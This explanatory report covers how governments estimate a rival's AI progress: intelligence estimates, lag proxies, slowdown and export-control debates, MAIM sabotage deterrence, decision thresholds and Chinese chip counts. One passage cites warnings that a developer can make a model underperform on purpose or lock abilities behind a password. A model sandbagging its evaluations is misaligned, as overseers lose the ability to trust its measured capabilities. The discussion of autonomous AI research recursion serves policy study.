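# Judging a rival state's AI progress, and convincing the rival of the judgement

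## What the judgement is and who makes it

Governments have long tried to find out how far foreign powers have come with technologies they keep partly hidden, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of these. A head of government who asks about a rival's AI wants to know both how advanced it is and what evidence supports that answer. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and China, each trying to assess the other, but the problem looks much the same for any pair of rivals.

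The result is a *holistic judgement*, a conclusion that experts draw from many kinds of evidence without a fixed formula or a single decisive measurement. Most of the people who prepare it work in the *intelligence community*, the government agencies that collect and analyse information about foreign powers.

### Why no instrument gives the answer

During the Cold War, American analysts could count Soviet missile silos on satellite photographs because silos are large and don't move. People still disagreed about what the missiles could do, but the count was useful. AI progress offers nothing comparable to count. It consists of trained models, the methods for making them and the people who know the methods. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. A thief can copy the file, and a laboratory can use the model on its own machines for months without telling anyone.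 The methods may exist only in internal notes and in the heads of a few hundred engineers.

Companies also publish less than they used to. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 came out without their training code and only 4 were fully open, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they were trained on. All three are American, so on this point an analyst in Beijing has a harder job than one in Washington.

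*Compute* is the computing power available for training and running AI. Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time, so a model can lose that status as others improve. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, which lets anyone, including a foreign government, run and test it. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities more cheaply. This complicates assessment because a distilled model may do well on tests even if its developers could not have built an equally capable model on their own.

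Analysts usually express the distance between two sides as a *lag*, the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. Nobody can observe a lag in general capability directly, so analysts use *proxies*, observable things that stand in for a quantity they cannot observe, such as chips imported, papers published or test scores.

The judgement also depends on what the rival is trying to do. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are running "several different AI races", towards efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. Some Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of building artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. But if Chan is right, an American who looks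 only at the strongest chatbot is measuring the race that American firms care about most. A state can trail in that race and lead in another, so nobody can answer the head of government's question until someone specifies which goal the progress is towards.

### How an estimate comes about

The most formal American product is the national intelligence estimate. Agencies first intercept communications, photograph sites from orbit, recruit sources and read what the rival publishes. Analysts who specialise in the country or the technology then decide how much to trust each report and what the reports imply together. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, oversees a draft, and representatives of the agencies go through it line by line in a stage officials call coordination. An agency that still disagrees at the end can record its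 dissent in the text.

That right matters a good deal where the question is technical. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, most agencies judged that a consignment of aluminium tubes were centrifuge parts. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge engineers, judged correctly that the tubes probably had another purpose. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes for all the agencies, contains a milder case of one agency speaking for itself. Its passage on the origins of COVID-19 attributes to the CIA alone the view that a research-related incident is the more likely explanation.

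Intelligence analysts distinguish *likelihood*, which is how probable a statement is, from *confidence*, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. An analyst might put the chance that a rival's best model is less than six months behind at 70 percent, but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests only on tests of released models. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the American rules for analysis, defines "likely" and "probably" as 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

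The makers of a public index choose indicators, apply them to everyone and publish the numbers so that readers can check them. The Next Web (2026) reported the Stanford index's comparison for March 2026, which used Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464. The Next Web described the American lead as less than three percentage points, apparently by dividing the difference of 39 by the score. But Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which the zero point is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful. A lead of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Neither figure measures a lag in time, and neither covers models that developers have not released. Fortune (2026) reported a different measure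 from the same index, which counted 1,953 newly funded American AI companies in a year, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Readers of an index have to weigh such measures against each other themselves, whereas the writer of an estimate has to do this for them.

Think tanks sometimes judge a rival's AI progress too. The American research organisation RAND judged in *Full Stack* (2025) that China's AI development will likely remain "at least a close second" to that of the United States. It cited state support for talent and research as strengths, and waste and a shortage of chips as weaknesses. Critics outside government can check the report's footnotes and disagree, which they can't do with a government estimate, though the estimate may draw on evidence that RAND did not have.

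A laboratory knows more about its own position than any outsider does, but it has reasons to slant what it reports. A firm seeking investors would want its lag to look short, though one that fears tighter export controls might want it to look long. The Cipher Brief compared DeepSeek's statement of its own lag, three to six months, with a figure of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

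### The bodies involved

On the American side, the passage that bears most directly on the task is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), and it calls for collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may have implications for national security. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the item under AI adoption and names the Energy Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Council as the bodies that would do the assessment. The think tank IAPS describes the passage as a recommendation, which is more accurate than calling it an order, because an action plan states policy but does not by itself give an agency money or new powers.

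The choice of bodies makes sense. The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, so the department has people who understand large computing projects and are allowed to read secret reporting. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests AI models. The National Security Council coordinates the departments for the president.

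Britain's counterpart to the National Intelligence Council is the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office. The staff of the Joint Intelligence Organisation draft its assessments. The committee works by consensus, and its papers, unlike American estimates, do not usually record dissents. Ministers can get technical knowledge from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

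China's main civilian intelligence agency is the Ministry of State Security, which has a research institute attached to it, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. The armed forces run their own intelligence services. It is not publicly known how these bodies reconcile their views of American AI, or whether an official may put a dissent in writing.

American witnesses have said more about what Chinese agencies collect. *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn*, by the Indian news agency IANS (2026), reports that Seth Jones, a national security expert, testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. He described extensive Chinese collection inside the United States, along with signals intelligence platforms in Cuba and ground facilities in Argentina. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports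 that former officials told the committee American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. This testimony comes only from the American side and covers what China collects, not what analysts in Beijing conclude from it. Still, stealing a rival's plans helps a state judge the rival's progress as well as copy its technology, because the plans show how far the rival has got.

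### What the American agencies have published about China

Each year the American intelligence community must give Congress an assessment of worldwide threats, and the unclassified version includes the agencies' joint view of China's AI. In March 2025 ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential country in AI by 2030. "Almost certainly" refers to the existence of the strategy, and the Chinese government had already announced its 2030 ambition in 2017. The agencies judged that Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They also noted a boom in generative AI and thought that China's armed forces "probably" planned to use language models for deception and network attacks.

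They were most specific about chips, saying that China had made progress in making advanced 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines but would have difficulty producing them in high quality and volume without the newest ones. The technology pages do not cover how far China's best models were behind the American ones.

A year later, AI had its own heading. Judging by the table of contents, it takes up about a page of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), in a chapter on technological challenges that Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, identifies as the first of its kind. The agencies now called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 aim. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the sentence that comes closest to an explanation, which is that China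 is driving adoption at scale through its talent pool, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. That sentence is about the spread of AI through an economy, one of Chan's several races, and not about progress at the frontier. "Most capable competitor" ranks China but doesn't indicate how far behind it is, and would fit a gap of three months as well as one of three years.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave senators the same judgement in a single sentence (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She gave no likelihood or level of confidence. She also cited no evidence, so listeners could not tell whether the agencies had relied on chip counts, tests of models, an intercepted conversation or newspaper reports.

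The public text is brief partly to protect *sources and methods*, the people, access and techniques that agencies use to obtain secrets, which disclosure can destroy. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in a classified setting, so a brief public text does not show that the classified reasoning is thin, but outsiders cannot check it. The account of who took part has also become shorter, though this may only be editing. In 2025 the foreword described a "coordinated" evaluation and mentioned foreign and external partners and experts. In 2026 ODNI dropped the word "coordinated" and named only the agencies and the wider government.

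### The four inputs

The published judgements include little of the reasoning behind them, so the inputs have to be worked out from what such a judgement would need. It would depend mainly on four: the rival's compute; its talent, meaning its researchers and the methods they have devised; the models it has released; and inside technical knowledge, which is what one's own laboratories know about building AI systems. Secret reporting can add to any of them.

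A released model shows the least a rival can do. The rival's compute suggests an upper limit, since a given stock of chips can carry out only so much training in a year. That limit isn't firm, because better methods get more out of the same chips, so the assessor also needs to know about the people who develop them. Inside knowledge helps narrow the range between the two. Someone who has trained a frontier model can say whether a rival's claimed training cost is plausible, or whether a published method would work at full scale.

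*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what a government would have to learn to measure the American lead over China. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, and they regard a race for national advantage as highly dangerous. They include the list because every strategy they consider, including a halt, depends on knowing what other countries can do.

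On compute, they ask how good China's best chips are, how many its factories can make, how quickly production could grow and how many chips are smuggled in. On talent, they ask how strong particular teams are, judging by education or earlier research, how good Chinese algorithmic improvements are and how far Chinese developers rely on Western research and infrastructure. For released models, they want clean comparisons on the same tests. They warn, however, that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose or lock some of its abilities behind a password, and that nobody has a general way to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

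Much of the list covers ways to monitor projects that publish nothing. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking data centres and checking whether the load on a nearby power grid reveals a training run. They would also watch for experts who stop publishing or disappear from public view. They propose whistleblower and interview programmes, and gaining access to the rival's models, by espionage if necessary, so that the state judging them can run its own tests.

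Several entries, including capital and regulation, fit none of the four inputs. The most troublesome is the chance that a Chinese project obtains the weights of an American frontier model through open release, purchase or hacking. A state that steals such a model has a frontier model even if its own chips and researchers could not have produced one, although it still needs compute to run the model at scale and skilled people to improve on it. An assessor who had counted every chip and read every paper correctly would then misjudge the lag, and would discover the mistake only if the state used the model openly or somebody noticed the theft.

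## Deciding what the judgement is for and how sure it must be

An intelligence agency could spend years working through Barnett and Scher's list, but a head of government may want an answer this month. What the agency should investigate first depends on how the head of government intends to use the answer. Three decisions recur in the American debate: how far to slow AI development at home, whether to tighten export controls on chips, and whether to threaten or sabotage a rival's project. These decisions require different facts about the rival and leave different amounts of room for error.

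### How far to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was improving faster than the work of making it safe, and that developers should slow down but not stop. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian ones.

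Amodei also set a limit on the slowing. According to the summary in Stefan Bauschard's critical reply, *The Race to What?* (2026), democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they came through unharmed, could give China military dominance. He repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. On this argument, the quantity that matters is how many months behind the Chinese projects are now.

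Nobody knows the budget very precisely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead but little more than a tenth of a twelve-month one, and the gap between Amodei's two figures is about four times as long as the delay. A government that slowed by exactly its middle estimate of the lead would fall behind about half the time. If it thinks falling behind is much worse than having gone a little too fast, it should rely on the low end of its estimate and slow only by an amount it is, say, 90 percent sure of having.

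*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from Epoch AI's estimate that America leads by about seven months. It suggests adding about two months, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold their best models internally for months while Chinese ones tend to release quickly. The article then considers how much of China's progress depends on America's. It cites the think tank IFP, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, that this should produce a lead of about 13 months on past trends, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese developers can also wait for training data to become cheaper, and adopt methods that American companies have already paid to prove. The article calls all this "drafting", the term for a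 cyclist riding in another's slipstream.

If that is right, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, which has less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* agrees and adds that China would have less worth stealing. In ChinaTalk's example, drafting is worth six months and American companies hold back their releases for six more. Chinese companies then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change. But delaying a release doesn't slow the research behind it. If a government restricted compute or the use of AI in AI research, ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose much of its lead, though probably not all.

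The decision therefore needs an estimate of the lag that would remain after a slowdown. Nobody can observe that lag, so analysts have to infer it from how much the rival copies. If Chinese laboratories depend on American work less than ChinaTalk suggests, then Amodei's simpler arithmetic is closer to the truth, and slowing for a month shortens the lead by about a month. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack argues that the real American edge is having about nine times as much compute, rather than a lead in months (he compares countries, whereas IFP compares leading laboratories). He argues that this edge will matter more as AI systems do more of the research.

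Chan points out that there are several AI races, and Bauschard objects that Amodei never specifies what the lead is in. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. Amodei's fear is military, so the relevant lag is in militarily useful abilities, which may be longer or shorter than the lag in chatbots.

An estimate of the lag in any area goes out of date within months, because a single release by either side can change the gap. A government that has used up most of its lead by slowing down would want a new estimate after every major release.

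### Whether to tighten export controls

Export controls work slowly, because a ban on selling chips to a rival leaves it with the chips it already has and reduces what it can add over the following years. A government considering a ban needs to know how fast the rival's computing capacity is growing, through its own factories, smuggling and computers rented abroad, and how much of that growth the ban would stop. The rival's present lag is a poor guide to this, since a rival seven months behind may be about to double its output of chips or may have no way of increasing it.

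Amodei's views on slowing down and on export controls support each other. Sweta Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that he wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights. He believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, leaving more time for safety. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now backs three bills for this purpose, and agrees with him that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models and says the task is largely to avoid squandering the lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from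 the controls it recommends. Its argument may still be correct, but a government would do better to get growth figures from another source.

ChinaTalk cites figures suggesting that the difference in compute would by itself produce a lead of 13 months, and that distillation reduces this to six or seven. If so, a government that looked only at the lag might decide that chip controls had failed. But the controls might be working well, with Chinese developers narrowing the gap by copying American models. The remedy would then be to restrict access to those models, since tighter chip controls would do little to stop the copying.

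Estimates of capacity should stay useful for longer than estimates of lag. Chip factories take years to build and large data centres take many months, so a figure from last year may still be usable unless a government has changed its rules or a big smuggling route has been discovered. Mistakes about capacity are also easier to correct, because a government that tightens controls needlessly loses sales and some goodwill but can loosen them again. It can therefore reasonably act on evidence far too weak to justify an attack.

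### Whether to threaten or disrupt a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They argue that a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all others and perhaps disable their nuclear deterrents, and that no rival could safely trust its promises not to. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it was finished, first with covert interference and cyberattacks, then, if these failed, with strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, each has a reason not to seek sole control. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which relied on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preventing a project from succeeding.

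This decision depends on how near the rival is to automating AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. A state that achieved this a few months before its rivals might turn a small lead into an enormous one. So a rival that trails today could still be the one to worry about if it is about to automate its research and others are not.

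This answer goes out of date faster than any other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks. If he is right, an accurate estimate could be useless by the time a president reads it.

MAIM depends on each side being able to see how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can. First, states would naturally watch compute, chips and data centres, but a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a more efficient way of learning from data could advance a project without changing any of these. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report and leaders to consider. Third, there are many laboratories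 to watch, at least a dozen in the United States by Arnold's count, and some have several sites. Fourth, spying can itself provoke a crisis, because the techniques that reveal a rival's progress also allow a state to steal its designs. Arnold adds that a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information so that it looks further behind than it is.

His main example of a surprise is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which astonished senior officials of two administrations and which the company attributed partly to better algorithms. R1 is good evidence that agencies can miss a clever method, but weaker evidence that they would miss recursion, since a large fleet of AI researchers would need a great deal of computing power to run. Someone counting chips is more likely to notice that than a new algorithm, and could also rule out smaller laboratories that don't have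 enough chips.

Arnold distinguishes two errors. In a *false positive*, or false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and launches its sabotage, but the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. In a *false negative*, or miss, American agencies fail to detect a powerful new architecture and nobody acts until it is too late. A government that receives an ambiguous warning risks a miss if it waits for better information and a false alarm if it attacks at once.

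### Red lines that nobody clearly crosses

A *red line* is an act or level of capability that a state has said would trigger a response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line: the rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and that state must be able to communicate it clearly. The other four concern whether the threat is believable, whether it outweighs what the rival hopes to gain, and whether the rival takes consequences into account at all.

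Fully automated AI research is a poor red line because little time remains to respond once a rival has deployed a system that can do it. A rival can also approach it in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. Suppose AI systems do 30 percent of a laboratory's research in one spring, 45 percent by the autumn and 60 percent a year later. None of these steps would justify an attack if the one before it did not. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the same tactic applied to hardware, with a state gradually adding compute and enlarging its training runs.

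Moving the line back to the capabilities that would make automation possible doesn't solve the problem either. MIRI points out that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it. Even they cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government has to judge it from a distance.

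Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a state cannot tell whether a rival has crossed the line, and so cannot make the well-aimed threat that was supposed to secure inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but a state would have to forbid much harmless AI along with the dangerous kind, which MIRI would mind less than most governments because it wants a halt anyway.

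Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States will spy on each other's projects and prepare to sabotage them anyway, and MAIM at least offers agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks about red lines and, eventually, verification. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

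Delaney makes similar counterpoints. NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. And since China would presumably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, the United States would learn China's limits before a war began. But he is far from certain that MAIM would work. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

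In these examples, the ambiguity is about how the other side will respond. The act itself is clear, since radar shows the Russian aircraft and everyone notices when the power grid fails. With AI research, the threatened state may be unsure whether the act has taken place at all. Being vague about its response may well deter a rival, but it doesn't help the state's own analysts find out what the rival has done. The reply that any race would have poor visibility may be true, but that makes the analyst's problem worse, because governments would still need a reliable judgement even if they rejected MAIM.

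### How probable is probable enough

How sure a government must be depends on what the two errors would cost. Suppose it must choose now between acting against a project and leaving it alone, and believes with probability *p* that the project is a real threat. Call the loss from a false alarm L_false and the loss from a missed threat L_miss, and count a correct decision as no loss. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_false, and leaving the project alone has an expected loss of *p* × L_miss. Acting is the better choice when

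(1 − *p*) × L_false < *p* × L_miss

or, after rearranging,

*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

If missing a real threat and acting on a false alarm are equally bad, the government should act when the threat is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability of a threat is above 10 percent, and if it is nineteen times as bad, above 5 percent.

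The formula assumes that acting removes the threat. MIRI doubts this, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy and any one attack is likely to reach only part of the hardware. If sabotage averts only a third of the loss, the government should divide L_miss by three, which raises the threshold.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold if acting averts the whole loss | Threshold if acting averts a third of it |
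|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

Officials who describe a rival's success as an existential threat are in effect making L_miss enormous, which pushes the threshold towards zero. The American directive on analysis defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent. With a threshold near zero, an adviser could judge that China was very unlikely to be on the verge of superintelligence, and under this formula the president should still attack.

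Thin evidence makes this worse. Suppose analysts think there is a 2 percent chance that a dangerous project exists, and then learn that the rival is stockpiling chips. They consider stockpiling three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't, so the probability rises to just under 6 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent the government acts, although in about 94 of 100 such cases there would be no project. Analysts working from a few ambiguous reports also can't reliably tell 2 percent from 6. An error of that size would rarely matter if the threshold were 50 percent, but here it decides whether the government acts, and public alarm about China could easily push the estimate up by that much.

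The formula is sound, but people often put the wrong values into it. Those who call a miss existential tend to treat a false alarm as a modest loss, though an unprovoked attack on a nuclear power could also end in catastrophe. If both errors could destroy the country, the two losses are closer to equal and the threshold moves back towards 50 percent. The loss from a false alarm also depends on what the government does. A mistaken private warning does little harm, so a government might send one at 5 percent, while a missile strike should require far more. Waiting is sometimes better than either choice in the formula. If a recursion would take many months, spending a few weeks gathering evidence may do little harm and prevent a war, but if it would take days, there may be no time to gather any.

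The rival can do the same calculation, so a state that lowers its threshold for acting gives the rival a reason to lower its own. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes it is losing, and so considers attacking first. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report warning that, if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

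### An exercise with intelligence of a crash programme

RAND tested a decision of this kind with people playing senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the participants discussed courses of action and recommended one to the president. In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

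Participants found that they had to judge technical claims before they could recommend anything. The Chinese timetable implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company said AGI had already arrived. Intelligence that a government has approved a plan to finish a programme in twelve months is evidence of what the government wants, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish in that time. Participants wanted the government to be able to establish quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation.

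The participants' recommendations reflected their beliefs about the stakes. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage were more willing to consider measures that might help American developers but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate their own. Those who put safety risks first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The participants had heard the same intelligence but disagreed about L_miss and L_false in the formula, and better intelligence about the programme would not by itself have settled that disagreement.

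Predd and colleagues describe these patterns without numbers. People in an exercise risk nothing by recommending a confrontation, so the exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what a government would do. How much time the participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. For an intelligence estimate, those procedures include the coordination stage, when an agency can dissent.

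## Estimating the rival's computing power

One early check on a crash programme like the one in RAND's exercise is whether the rival has enough chips for it. Compute is the easiest of the four inputs to count, because chips are physical goods that pass through factories and customs offices and are recorded in company accounts.

An analyst first adds up the chips a country makes, buys legally, smuggles in and rents abroad. The analyst then subtracts chips that have failed or sit idle, and estimates what share of the rest one developer holds and how much of that share goes into a single training run. Each step adds error, so an estimate for one run is much less certain than the national total.

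Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by the H100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to satisfy American export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model for users.

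Aqib Zakaria counted all four sources in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026. He thinks each range below has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
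| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders, data-centre projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

### Chips made at home and legal imports

Huawei's Ascend chips make up about three quarters of the domestic figure. Outsiders cannot watch its production lines, so they estimate output from the supply of the scarcest component. Epoch AI thinks this is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch added up the memory Huawei could obtain from Chinese suppliers, old stockpiles and smugglers, and allowed for one model that uses a simpler kind. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship.

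Chan says the main bottleneck is the foundries that make the processors. He cites a report that they aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. If Epoch is right about memory, many of the extra processors would lack suitable memory, and an analyst who counted wafers would predict far too many chips. Company plans can also lead to overestimates. Chan reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, puts its 2025 shipments at about 142,000.

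Analysts can also overestimate a rival's manufacturing capacity by counting chips it assembled from foreign parts. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, so the company's recent output overstates what Chinese factories could sustain alone.

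This may help explain a much lower American figure. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. A forecast of what Chinese factories could produce from scratch would leave out many of the chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. An official responsible for export controls also has some reason to prefer a low figure.

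Legal imports are the best-documented part of the count, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the October 2022 export controls without a separate version for China. Customs records are of limited help because, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains, their product codes cover all processors and computer assemblies and can't separate AI chips from ordinary ones.

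Legal imports are much harder to forecast, since a rule change can alter them within months. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that the United States would refuse to license certain chips for China with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of each product at half the volume sold to American customers. Zakaria's total leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which three million H200s go to China in 2026, which would more than double Zakaria's total.

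### Smuggled chips

The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria added his own estimate for 2025 and reached a two-year total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives 660,000 for the period to the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

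Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first used export allegations from indictments and press investigations, which totalled almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found in China by the volume each probably handled. The export method gave about 530,000 H100e and the resale method about 700,000. The combined median is nearer the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails.

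Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on the share that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, though it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply about 375,000 smuggled H100e, and a rate of 10 percent would imply three million. The evidence doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. New cases are also hard to interpret, since they may reflect more smuggling or better policing. When prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

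Epoch's estimate is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23 percent higher in the number of chips, so they disagree more about the kind of chip than about the number. Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 has about 2.5 times the power of an H100. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about a third of its 140,000 chips were older A100s (Epoch assumes about a sixth), so its figure comes to only about 103,000 H100e. Zakaria counted all 140,000 chips as H100s.

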